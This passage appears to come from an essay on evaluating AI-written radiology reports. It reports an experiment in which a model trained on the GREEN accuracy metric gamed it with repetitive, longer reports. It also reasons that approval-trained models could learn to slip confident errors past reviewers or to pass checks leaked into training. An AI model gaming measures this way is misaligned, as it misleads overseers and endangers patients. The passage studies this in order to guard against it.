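This is an inference from how training works, and none of the studies above tested it with human reviewers. Corbière and colleagues cite a related experiment in which developers trained a model to write radiology reports that scored well on GREEN, an automatic measure of accuracy. The measure gave higher scores to reports that were up to two and a half times as long, with most of the extra length coming from repetition. A human reviewer would notice that much repetition, but might not notice a confident sentence about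 a part of the image that is hard to read.

Tumours don't adapt to radiologists in this way. A small cancer behind the heart is hard to see, but it doesn't become more common because radiologists miss it. A hospital can therefore measure its radiologists' sensitivity and use the figure for some time, as long as its patients and equipment stay much the same. A company that retrains its model on reviewers' approval would have to measure again after each round. The old controls might no longer be suitable, because they contain the previous model's errors. The company would need new controls from thorough checks of the new model's accepted outputs, and it should keep the results of those checks out of the training data, or the model could learn to pass them too.
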